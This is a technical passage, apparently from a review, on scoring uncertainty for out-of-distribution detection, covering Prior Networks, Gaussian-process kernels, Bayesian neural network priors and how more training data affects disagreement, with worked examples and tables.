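Differential entropy can be negative because a density can exceed 1, but only the order of the scores matters for detection. Mutual information and differential entropy both rank the flat Dirichlet above the two sharp ones, as a detector should. But (34, 34, 34) and (100, 1, 1) have the same precision and nearly the same mutual information, while their differential entropies differ widely. This is an example of Malinin and Gales's observation that differential entropy also captures elements of data uncertainty.

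The scores disagree on the last row. Parameters below 1 push the density towards the edges and corners of the triangle, so typical draws are confident predictions of different classes. *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) also describes mutual information growing as the parameters approach zero. By differential entropy, this distribution is the least uncertain of the four, because most of the triangle has almost no density. The choice of score therefore depends on whether unfamiliar inputs should produce a flat distribution or one whose draws are confident but conflicting.

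### How the two spreads add up

A Prior Network with a full posterior has two sources of spread: each parameter setting gives a distribution over μ, and the settings may differ from one another. The chain rule of information theory gives the contribution of each. The information that μ and θ together carry about the label splits in either order (all quantities are for a given x and D):

I(y; μ, θ) = I(y; μ) + I(y; θ | μ) = I(y; θ) + I(y; μ | θ)

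In the three-factor model, the label depends on θ only through μ. Anyone who knows μ already has the label probabilities, and learning θ as well adds nothing, so I(y; θ | μ) = 0. This leaves

I(y; μ) = I(y; θ) + I(y; μ | θ)

The same result follows directly from entropies. Write m_θ for the average prediction of one setting, μ̄ for the average over all settings, and E for an average over whatever varies inside the brackets. Then

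I(y; θ) = H(μ̄) − E[H(m_θ)]

I(y; μ | θ) = E[H(m_θ)] − E[H(μ)]

Adding I(y; θ) and I(y; μ | θ) cancels the middle entropy and leaves H(μ̄) − E[H(μ)], the mutual information of the whole distribution over predictions. I(y; θ) measures disagreement between parameter settings, and I(y; μ | θ) measures the average spread within a setting.

In an ordinary network, the softmax returns a single μ for fixed x and θ, so I(y; μ | θ) is zero and I(y; μ) equals I(y; θ). Epistemic and distributional uncertainty are therefore the same quantity for such networks.

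A Prior Network can have distributional uncertainty without epistemic uncertainty, or the reverse. Suppose two parameter settings have equal posterior probability and both output Dirichlet(1, 1, 1). Their outputs are identical, so the epistemic term is zero and all of the 0.265 nats is distributional. Suppose instead that one setting outputs exactly (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the other exactly (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The average prediction is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.857, and each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.394. The difference, 0.463, is all epistemic.

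Most cases would fall in between. For example, if the settings output Dirichlet(18, 1, 1) and Dirichlet(1, 18, 1), the two averages are the same as before but the precision is 20. The disagreement between the averages is unchanged, and the spread within each setting adds a little uncertainty.

| Output of the two settings | Epistemic, between settings | Distributional, within settings | Total for μ |
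|---|---|---|---|
| Both Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Exact points, favouring cat and dog | 0.463 | 0 | 0.463 |
| Dirichlet(18, 1, 1) and Dirichlet(1, 18, 1) | 0.463 | 0.042 | 0.505 |

Malinin and Gales call the total, I(y; μ), "distributional uncertainty" and attribute its spread to that instead of to model uncertainty. By the chain rule, that label is accurate only when the epistemic term is zero. Under a full posterior, the total includes both the epistemic and distributional terms.

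They also suggest the mutual information between μ and θ, which does not involve the label and measures how much the distributions from different settings of θ differ. For the two exact points it is log 2, or 0.693, because seeing μ identifies the setting. A single label is weaker evidence about the setting, so its mutual information with θ is only 0.463.

The split between epistemic and distributional uncertainty also depends on how the model is written. Suppose the plausible parameter settings of an ordinary Bayesian neural network give predictions spread evenly over the triangle. Then p(μ|x,D) is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), and the 0.265 nats is entirely epistemic. If a Prior Network with a single parameter setting outputs the same Dirichlet, the 0.265 nats is entirely distributional. Both models have the same p(μ|x,D), so no score calculated from it can distinguish them.

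### Replacing the posterior by one setting

Integrating over θ is as hard for a Prior Network as for any other network. Malinin and Gales avoid it by assuming that one trained setting, θ̂, is enough "given appropriate regularization and training data size". Formally, they replace the posterior by a distribution with all its mass on θ̂:

p(θ|D) = δ(θ − θ̂), which gives p(μ | x, D) ≈ p(μ | x, θ̂)

Later work has adopted this step, often in nearly the same words. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) repeats the condition about regularization and data size, and the thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses the assumption to derive the closed form for mutual information. The step saves a lot of computing time because a single pass through one network replaces many passes or many networks.

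However, a point estimate of the parameters makes the epistemic term zero, whatever the training data. In the mixed case above, it keeps only the setting that training reaches, for example the one that outputs Dirichlet(18, 1, 1). The detector then receives a prediction of 0.9 for "cat" and a mutual information of 0.042 nats. With both settings, the mutual information would have been 0.505 nats, and the prediction would have been split between cat and dog.

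Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, raise a deeper objection to evidential deep learning, a common name for methods in which one network outputs a distribution over predictions. They argue that distributional uncertainty should depend on the dataset, and that collapsing the posterior to a single parameter setting removes the randomness that would create this dependence. The network then has to fit a target distribution whose sharpness the designer sets. On their account, the resulting spread works more like a detector's score than a measure of what the data leave uncertain.

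Their remedy is to restore a procedure that produces different parameter settings from the same data, such as training from several random starts, and to let p(μ|x,D) reflect that variation. This brings back the extra computation. As Shen and colleagues state openly, it also brings back the assumption behind ordinary Bayesian detection that plausible parameter settings agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Adding a layer does not remove the need for this assumption. Malinin and Gales had tried to avoid it by training the network directly on how to behave on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the result depend on that training.

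The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) likewise notes that using a point estimate of the parameters makes it impossible to measure model uncertainty through their posterior. It lists a few exceptions that combine both layers, including *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020).

Ulmer and colleagues also illustrate the appeal of the extra layer with a dataset of three iris species, separated by petal measurements. They compare 50 separately trained networks, 50 dropout predictions and one Prior Network. At a test point far from all the data and about equally distant from the three species, the ensemble and the dropout model still favoured two of the species, while the Prior Network gave an almost flat density. At another point, in a gap between two species, the Prior Network's density was concentrated on one of them, with only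 some uncertainty about the rest. A few hand-picked points in two dimensions can show the intended behaviour but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

### Epistemic, aleatoric or a third kind

Researchers disagree about how to classify distributional uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty because it lies in p(μ|x,θ) rather than in the parameter posterior p(θ|D). They argue that this distinction separates cases where the data don't determine the model's parameters from cases where there is no evidence about an input. Ordinary Bayesian averaging merges these cases, and they cite work showing that parameter uncertainty is not always high on OOD inputs.

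The chain rule shows that their distinction is coherent when a model has both layers, but it is harder to maintain under a point estimate of the parameters. For Dirichlet networks, the survey lists the precision α0 as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and mutual information as a measure of distributional uncertainty. Both come from the same Dirichlet, and for a given mean, mutual information always falls as the precision rises, so the two labels refer to the same spread.

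Shen and colleagues instead call distributional uncertainty a kind of epistemic uncertainty, because it reflects a lack of knowledge and should vanish wherever the model has seen unlimited data. This fits Hüllermeier and Waegeman's standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of total uncertainty. For example, a classifier trained on daytime scenes is uncertain about a car at night, and training it on labelled night scenes would remove that uncertainty.

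The case for calling distributional uncertainty aleatoric comes from new classes. The blog post *Distributional Uncertainty* considers a classifier that models only three of the classes that exist. An image from a fourth class gets a wrong label however large the network and however many images of the three classes it has seen, so the error is irreducible within that model. The uncertainty becomes epistemic again if the designer models all possible classes, or adds an "undefined" class and supplies examples of it. The post concludes that if distributional uncertainty counts as aleatoric, a single network can learn to detect it from OOD training data.

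That argument shows that the error is irreducible, but this doesn't necessarily make the uncertainty aleatoric. Data uncertainty presupposes true label probabilities, and an airplane has none over cat, dog and horse. The uncertainty is about whether any of the labels applies to the airplane, and more knowledge can resolve it. The post is more convincing when it concludes that the classification of this uncertainty depends on how one defines the model, as the aleatoric–epistemic split does in general.

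In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all the uncertainty is epistemic as measured by mutual information, yet no amount of training data reduces it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how data are acquired, and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples reduce and a part that only a different mechanism of observation reduces. The night scenes suggest why this matters for detection, since more daytime images need not help with them, but images from a camera that runs after dark would.

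Much of the disagreement eases if "distributional" describes the source of uncertainty and "epistemic" describes its nature. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes this distinction for the physicists' terms "statistical" and "systematic", which classify uncertainty by its source rather than by whether it is aleatoric or epistemic. Mismatch with the training data is also a source, and the resulting uncertainty can still be epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, arguing that the aleatoric–epistemic division itself conflates several quantities, and tries to separate them by starting from a decision and its loss.

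Malinin and Gales soon changed their vocabulary. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018), they wrote that Bayesian approaches model distributional uncertainty through model uncertainty, and they gave the two mutual informations different labels. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019), they used the term "knowledge uncertainty" and gave both "epistemic" and "distributional" as other names for it. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) keeps the new term and describes a Prior Network as a single model that emulates an ensemble. Under this description, the Dirichlet stands in for disagreement between parameter settings, and distributional uncertainty is no longer a separate third kind.

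Other authors have not settled on one usage. *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) keeps all three layers, and the Fisher-information paper calls the Dirichlet's mutual information "distributional uncertainty". *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) and the graph-data paper both list the same quantity as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still associate Prior Networks with "Dirichlet distributional uncertainty".

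*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses "distributional aleatoric uncertainty" for E[H(μ)], the average entropy of the individual predictions. Malinin and Gales subtract this same term from the total uncertainty to obtain distributional uncertainty, so comparing results requires checking the formula behind the name.

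## How the prior and the architecture decide where sampled models disagree

Models sampled from a Bayesian network may agree on unfamiliar inputs because the posterior is poorly approximated, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that the exact posterior would make them disagree. If a model class contains only two functions and the data rule one out, no disagreement remains on any input. D'Angelo and Henning asked whether the exact posterior would detect OOD inputs any better than an approximation. They point out that researchers often use OOD benchmarks to promote new approximations, which makes sense only if the true posterior is a good detector.

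Where sampled models disagree depends on the function-space prior, the distribution over input-output functions that the architecture and the parameter prior imply before any data are seen. Functions that fit the training data can differ on other inputs only in ways that this prior allows.

### Gaussian processes and very wide networks

Gaussian process models can have an exact formula for the posterior. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) specify it completely. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, so k(x, x) is the prior variance at x. If the labels are real numbers with Gaussian noise, the posterior is another Gaussian process, and computing it takes only matrix algebra.

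Some neural networks become Gaussian processes as their layers widen. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum over its H hidden units. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ_w²/H, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian as H goes to infinity. Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in 1996, and others extended it to deeper networks in 2018. The kernel is

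k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(u) h(u′)]

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias, h is the activation function, and u and u′ are the values that reach a hidden unit from x and x′. Changing the activation function therefore changes the kernel, and with it the function-space prior.

### What the training data do to the variance

Suppose the training inputs are x_1 to x_n and the noise variance is σ². The posterior variance of the function at a new input x* is

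Var f(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

Here k* contains the kernel values between x* and each training input, K contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it. For a given kernel and noise level, the variance depends only on the inputs, not on the training labels, so it seems well suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

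Whether it works depends on the kernel. The squared-exponential kernel, also called the RBF kernel, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²))

where the length-scale l sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. The prior variance is 1 everywhere. Writing β_i for the entries of (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*, the posterior variance becomes

Var f(x*) = 1 − Σ_i β_i k(x*, x_i)

Each kernel in the sum is a bump centred on a training input. A kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate p(x) from samples, is also a sum of such bumps, so D'Angelo and Henning loosely describe the uncertainty as a constant minus p(x). The model starts out equally uncertain everywhere, and each training input lowers the uncertainty only nearby.

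The comparison is looser than their derivation suggests. Contrary to what they state, the weights β_i can be negative. With l = 1, noise variance 0.01 and training inputs at 1 and 2, the weights at x* = 0 are 0.81 and −0.35. The variance also saturates. One training input at x = 1 lowers the variance there from 1 to 0.0099, and ten copies lower it only to 0.0010, although they would raise a plain sum of the bumps tenfold. The variance is therefore a much better indicator of whether there are data nearby than of how many there are.

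The table shows how much the kernel matters in an example with one training input, at x = 1, and a noise variance of again 0.01. It compares the RBF kernel of length-scale 1 with the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, which describes straight lines through the origin, f(x) = θx, with a standard Gaussian prior on the slope θ.

| Input x | RBF: prior variance | RBF: posterior variance | xx′: prior variance | xx′: posterior variance |
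|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.636 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (training input) | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.000 | 16 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 100 | 0.990 |

Under the RBF kernel, the covariance between x = 4 and the training input is only 0.011, so the variance at x = 4 stays at 0.9999. Under the kernel xx′, the single observation nearly fixes the slope and removes 99% of the prior variance at every input except zero. The variance at x = 4 drops from 16 to about 0.16, although the nearest data are three units away. There are no data at x = 0 either, but the variance there is zero because every sampled line passes through the origin. A detector based on this variance would therefore rank x = 0 as more familiar than the training input.

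### ReLU, cosine and RBF networks

D'Angelo and Henning applied exact inference to infinitely wide networks. Their main test had 20 training points in two clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They treated the task as regression and measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the function values. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide ReLU network also solved the task, but its uncertainty did not follow the clusters.

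The density argument fails for ReLU networks because the prior variance is not constant and the kernel does not measure distance. With one hidden layer and σ_w² = σ_b² = 1, the prior variance is 1.5 at the origin, 3.5 at (2, 2) and 19.5 at (6, 6). The kernel between (2, 2) and (6, 6) is about 7.5, more than twice its value of 3.5 between (2, 2) and itself. An observation at (2, 2) therefore constrains the function even far outside the cluster.

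Other activation functions come closer to the RBF kernel. With cosine units, the kernel contains a term that falls exponentially with squared distance, and the remaining distance-dependent term vanishes quickly as the inputs move away from the origin. The resulting uncertainty looked the same as the RBF kernel's. An RBF network, whose hidden units are bump-shaped functions with randomly placed centres, gave similar results near the data, but its uncertainty faded towards the edges of the plane because the prior placed most centres near the origin. On a harder dataset of two concentric rings, the RBF kernel and the RBF network were uncertain in the central hole and in the gap between the rings, while ReLU networks were not.

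To test whether these results also hold at finite width, D'Angelo and Henning sampled finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method that comes closest to the exact posterior. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network. The pattern persisted when they switched from regression to two-class classification, using 5 hidden units for the ReLU network, 100 for the cosine network and 500 for the RBF network. The sampled ReLU networks agreed in some regions without training data. However, the variance formula does not apply to classification, so the density argument has no direct counterpart there.

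The prior over the weights matters too, even with a fixed architecture. One experiment compared two priors on a one-dimensional regression, one whose variance shrinks with layer width and one whose variance does not. Both posteriors fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainties away from it. Good performance on test data from the training distribution therefore does not show that a prior suits OOD detection.

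They also propose a test that needs no OOD dataset. If low uncertainty indicates familiar inputs, then inputs sampled mainly from low-uncertainty regions should look like the training data. If they don't, the uncertainty estimate has failed in a way that a few chosen OOD datasets could miss.

### Images and the cost of a good prior

The RBF kernel lost its advantage when D'Angelo and Henning tested it on images. They split the MNIST digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1. For each pair, they trained a Gaussian process on 1,000 images. The unfamiliar inputs were either the other eight digits or clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The table shows averages over the five pairs.

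| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length-scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length-scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length-scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, σ_w² = 1 | 98.9% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine, σ_w² = 100 | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The ReLU kernel detected clothing better than all the RBF kernels. On the other digits, most kernels scored about the same, with differences much smaller than the variation between digit pairs. The two-dimensional plots therefore did not predict which kernel would best detect unfamiliar images.

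D'Angelo and Henning attribute the weakness of the RBF kernel to Euclidean distance, which compares images pixel by pixel. Some unfamiliar images are closer to a training image than some familiar test images are. A short length-scale gives those test images high uncertainty, a long one gives the unfamiliar images low uncertainty, and no length-scale in between avoids both errors. With the ReLU kernel, the points of lowest uncertainty on planes through image space barely looked like digits, so the kernel's high AUROC does not mean that low uncertainty identifies the training distribution.

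Another experiment suggests that a prior can be good for prediction but bad for detection. The data followed a sine wave over a limited range. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty rose outside that range, as a detector needs. With a periodic kernel, which encodes the knowledge that the function repeats, the model remained confident there. The periodic kernel also had a higher log marginal likelihood (the log probability of the training data under the prior), at −23.5 against −27.6. Its average test error was lower, at 0.014 against 0.029, although the error bars overlapped.

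If the function is periodic, the confident predictions outside the range are correct. They are a failure only if the aim is to flag every input that is unlikely under p(x). Still, the marginal likelihood is a standard criterion for choosing between priors, and here it is higher for the prior that gives worse OOD detection. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that better generalisation can worsen OOD detection, and one constructed example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

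The evidence is also limited in scale. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) say they restricted an earlier workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, to low-dimensional problems because of the computation required. The later image experiments used only 1,000 training images per task and treated classification as regression. They show that exact inference does not guarantee good detection, but not how the exact posterior of a large image classifier would behave.

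### Confidence far from the data

More favourable results exist for inputs that are very far away. A single ReLU network usually becomes arbitrarily confident as its input grows, and Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights can prevent this in two-class networks. Suppose the network's output before the final logistic function s has mean m and variance v across the distribution. The averaged probability of the first class is then approximately

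s(m / √(1 + πv/8))

When an input is multiplied by a large number δ, the mean grows in proportion to δ and the variance in proportion to δ². The square root of the variance therefore also grows in proportion to δ, so the fraction levels off and the probability stays below 1. The table shows this for a model with a single weight of mean 2, applied to the input δ. The last row includes a later remedy, which adds δ³/3 to the variance.

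| Distribution over the weight | δ = 1 | δ = 10 | δ = 100 | δ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian, variance 9 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian, variance 1, plus cubic term | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

With a variance of 1, the confidence stays below 1 but is still higher at δ = 100 than at δ = 1. The theorem limits confidence far from the training data, but it does not guarantee that distant inputs get lower confidence than familiar ones. Each sampled network is still overconfident on distant inputs, where it is almost certain of one class. The average stays below 1 only because about 2% of the sampled weights are negative and favour the other class.

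The proof requires two classes and a Gaussian distribution, but the Gaussian need not approximate the true posterior and can cover only the last layer's weights. The limit depends on the covariance. With a Laplace approximation, a larger prior variance lowers confidence both far from the training data and near it, as the table's third row shows. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore tuned the prior variance to give high confidence on validation images and low confidence on images of random noise. Their choice of noise to represent unfamiliar inputs thus influenced the prior.

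They tested this on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100, using the largest average probability as the score. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a last-layer Laplace approximation raised the AUROC from 0.113 for the ordinary network to 0.995. With ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the same approximation reached 1.000 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.096 on MNIST, where the network was usually more confident on the noise than on the digits. A Laplace approximation over all layers raised the MNIST AUROC to 0.973. The gains were much smaller on real images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, the last-layer approximation raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964.

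The same three researchers proposed a remedy in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They add a Gaussian process to the output of a trained Bayesian network. The process has mean zero, so it leaves the mean output unchanged. It is equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units spread across the input space, more of which become active as an input moves away from the origin. Its variance is negligible near the origin, where they centre the training data, and grows with the cube of the distance from it. The denominator in the formula therefore grows faster than the mean, and they proved that the probability of each of the C classes approaches 1/C.

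Ordinary images can only be so far apart in pixel space, so Kristiadi and his co-authors also applied the process to the network's internal features. They tuned the added variance either on familiar validation images alone or on both those and smoothed noise images. The following table shows the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets (lower is better).

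| Training data | Last-layer Laplace | With added process, tuned on familiar images | With added process, tuned with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

On MNIST, the process helped greatly even without tuning on noise images. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the improvement came from that tuning, which also slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. A guarantee about infinitely distant inputs is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform on other photographs.

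### Directions that the training data never vary

A posterior can also be wide for a reason that harms prediction. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) begins with the corner pixels of MNIST images, which are always black. These pixels have value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them do not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior equals their prior. When noise brightens the corners at test time, every sampled network multiplies the new pixel values by weights drawn at random from the prior.

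Ordinary training with weight decay avoids this problem. It searches for the single most probable setting of the weights, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero makes zero the most probable value of any weight that the data don't constrain. The corners then don't affect the network's output, whatever they contain. Deep ensembles trained with weight decay behave in much the same way.

Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same problem arises whenever the training inputs don't vary in some direction, such as when two pixels are always equal. In a convolutional network, the relevant directions are those of the small image patches that the first layer processes. Adding a second feature that is always zero in training to the earlier kernel example shows this effect. For f(x) = θ_1x_1 + θ_2x_2 and one training input at (1, 0), the variance at (4, 0) is 0.16, but at (0, 4) it stays at its prior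 value of 16.

In a model that is linear in its parameters, the random contributions cancel in the average prediction. In a ReLU network they generally do not, because the units set negative values to zero before the next layer sums its inputs. This can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 test images with the strongest pixelation, a ResNet-20 network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary training, although it was more than 5 percentage points better on clean test images. On MNIST images with added brightness or fog, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

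Their remedy, a prior called EmpCov, gives the first-layer weights a covariance proportional to that of the training inputs, plus a small constant. Weights along directions in which the inputs don't vary then stay close to zero. The prior doesn't use the training labels. It improved accuracy under most kinds of shift, especially noise, though on some corruptions the Bayesian network still did worse than an ordinarily trained one.

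The random weights may be useful for detection because they can make the sampled networks disagree about an image that varies in a new direction. A prior that suppresses these weights should make predictions on noisy digits more reliable, but it should also remove some of the disagreement that would reveal the noise. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to classify noisy digits or to flag them. Neither prior helps much with an unfamiliar image that varies only in directions the training images already cover.

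Small training sets leave more directions without variation, and Izmailov and his co-authors found that Bayesian networks could be less accurate than ordinary ones when data were scarce. Bayesian networks can still be better at detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 MNIST or CIFAR-10 images and found that Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding scores from deterministic networks.

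### Choosing the prior over functions directly

It seems sensible to specify the function-space prior directly instead of through the weights, because a statement such as "the function varies smoothly over distances of about 1" translates easily into a kernel but not into a distribution over millions of weights. *FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) starts with a Gaussian process that expresses such beliefs. During training, it evaluates the network at a set of inputs called context points and penalises outputs there that are improbable under the process. It then fits a Laplace approximation that uses the same prior. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the average prediction returned to the prior beyond the data and the variance increased, while an ordinary Laplace approximation remained confident.

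An alternative is to fit an approximate posterior that makes the training labels probable, while penalizing its KL divergence from the prior. However, this divergence is usually infinite between distributions over functions, because a network with finitely many weights can produce only a small subset of the functions that a typical Gaussian process allows. *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) replaces it with a version that stays finite. The method also compares the network with the prior at selected inputs, called measurement points.

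The choice of these points strongly affects OOD detection. Both papers include experiments with random points and with images of Japanese characters from KMNIST. The table shows how accurately a single threshold separates familiar from unfamiliar images, not AUROC.

| Method | Trained on MNIST | Trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Laplace, as reported in *FSP-Laplace* | 0.907 | 0.801 |
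| FSP-Laplace, random points | 0.895 | 0.797 |
| FSP-Laplace, KMNIST images | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| Cinquin and Bamler, random points | 0.921 | 0.853 |
| Cinquin and Bamler, KMNIST images | 0.980 | 0.997 |

With random context points, FSP-Laplace did no better than the ordinary Laplace approximation. Random pixels rarely resemble a real image, so they do little to control the network's behaviour on real images. The KMNIST images provided that control, but they also specified where the method should be uncertain. The result therefore depends on having context images that resemble those the network will be given, although Cinquin and colleagues stress that their method does not assume that context points are in or out of distribution.

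D'Angelo and Henning had already raised this objection to function-space priors. Such methods enforce the desired behaviour only on inputs that someone must specify in advance, which D'Angelo and Henning compare to training on OOD data. In one of their examples, a weight prior designed to imitate a Gaussian process matched it inside the chosen interval but not outside.

The difficulty is smaller when inputs have few features, because random points can cover the space. On 11 tabular regression datasets, Cinquin and Bamler used only uniformly drawn points, and their method had the best average rank for OOD detection among the Bayesian networks they compared. On the Boston housing data it scored 0.893, against 0.557 for an ordinary Laplace approximation. But on the Concrete dataset it scored 0.656 while an exact Gaussian process reached 0.933, so the network's approximation can lose much of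 what a good prior offers.

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes function-space priors easier to build or learn. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, train the activation functions and find that a single wide hidden layer can then match a chosen prior. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that learns a prior over weights from related tasks. The method also makes it possible to study how much the choice of approximation matters once the prior is good. In *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a function-space prior gave more accurate and better calibrated forecasts of ship movements than a prior over weights. This is evidence of better prediction, but the periodic example shows that better prediction need not mean better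 detection.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (October 2026) proposes placing the prior on the distribution that produced the data. Each draw from the posterior is a possible data distribution, and the network that minimises the average loss under it is one sampled model. The method aims to preserve uncertainty in gaps between clusters of data, where common approximations over weights often underestimate it. The prior includes a base distribution that represents what the designer expects the data to look like before seeing any. In regions without training data, disagreement between the sampled networks therefore still depends on the choice of base distribution, which cannot be checked against the data.

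## What more training data does to disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that can be "explained away given enough data", a phrase Young quotes from Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal. A detector needs more data to reduce disagreement on familiar inputs, where low disagreement prevents false alarms, but not on unfamiliar ones. An airplane is still unfamiliar to a classifier of cats, dogs and horses after it trains on a million more photographs of those animals. If the extra photographs also remove the disagreement about the airplane, the detector can no longer use disagreement to flag it.

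### When the data settle the function everywhere

D'Angelo and Henning describe a thought experiment in which training data remove the disagreement used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The model class contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The training data come from g and cover a limited region. Once the data have identified g, the function is known everywhere, so no disagreement remains inside or outside that region.

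With noisy labels, this happens gradually. Suppose there are two classes, and g gives the first a probability of 0.8 at every input while h gives it 0.2. Before any data arrive, the mutual information is 0.193 nats at every input. Each label from the first class multiplies the odds in favour of g by 4, and each label from the second divides them by 4. After ten labels, eight of them from the first class, the odds are 4,096 to 1, and the mutual information is about 0.0002 nats at every input, including those unlike any in the training set.

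A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that flexibility alone does not guarantee a better outcome. Li and colleagues argue more generally that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior collapses and the model becomes extremely confident in its parameters. If epistemic uncertainty were the right measure, they reason, its absence would mean that OOD inputs no longer exist, which is absurd. As part of a wider case against using classifiers for OOD detection, they conclude that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve the problem.

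They illustrate the argument with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the network's features fixed and trained a single linear layer on top to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation for the posterior over that layer's parameters. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single parameter setting.

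A collapse in disagreement is likely in this experiment because ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, so a three-class layer has only about 1,500 parameters, and a few thousand images can determine most of them. The posterior also left out uncertainty about the features. The plotted score was the largest average probability, which mixes epistemic with data uncertainty, so the experiment does not isolate the effect on mutual information.

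A shrinking score doesn't necessarily make a detector worse, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. In a regression with f(x) = θx, the standard deviation of f(x) at an unfamiliar input, x = 10, is ten times that at a familiar one, x = 1, however narrow the posterior over θ becomes. Classification is different, because class probabilities barely change once the logits are far apart. The table shows this at the same two inputs for a two-class model with one weight, whose posterior is Gaussian with mean 2.

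| Posterior variance of the weight | Mutual information at x = 1 | Mutual information at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.000000002 |

With a variance of 1, the 2% of sampled weights that are negative still produce disagreement at x = 10, and the unfamiliar input scores higher than the familiar one. With a variance of 0.01, negative weights practically never occur, so every sampled model gives the same class a probability close to 1 at x = 10. The unfamiliar input then scores lower than the familiar one.

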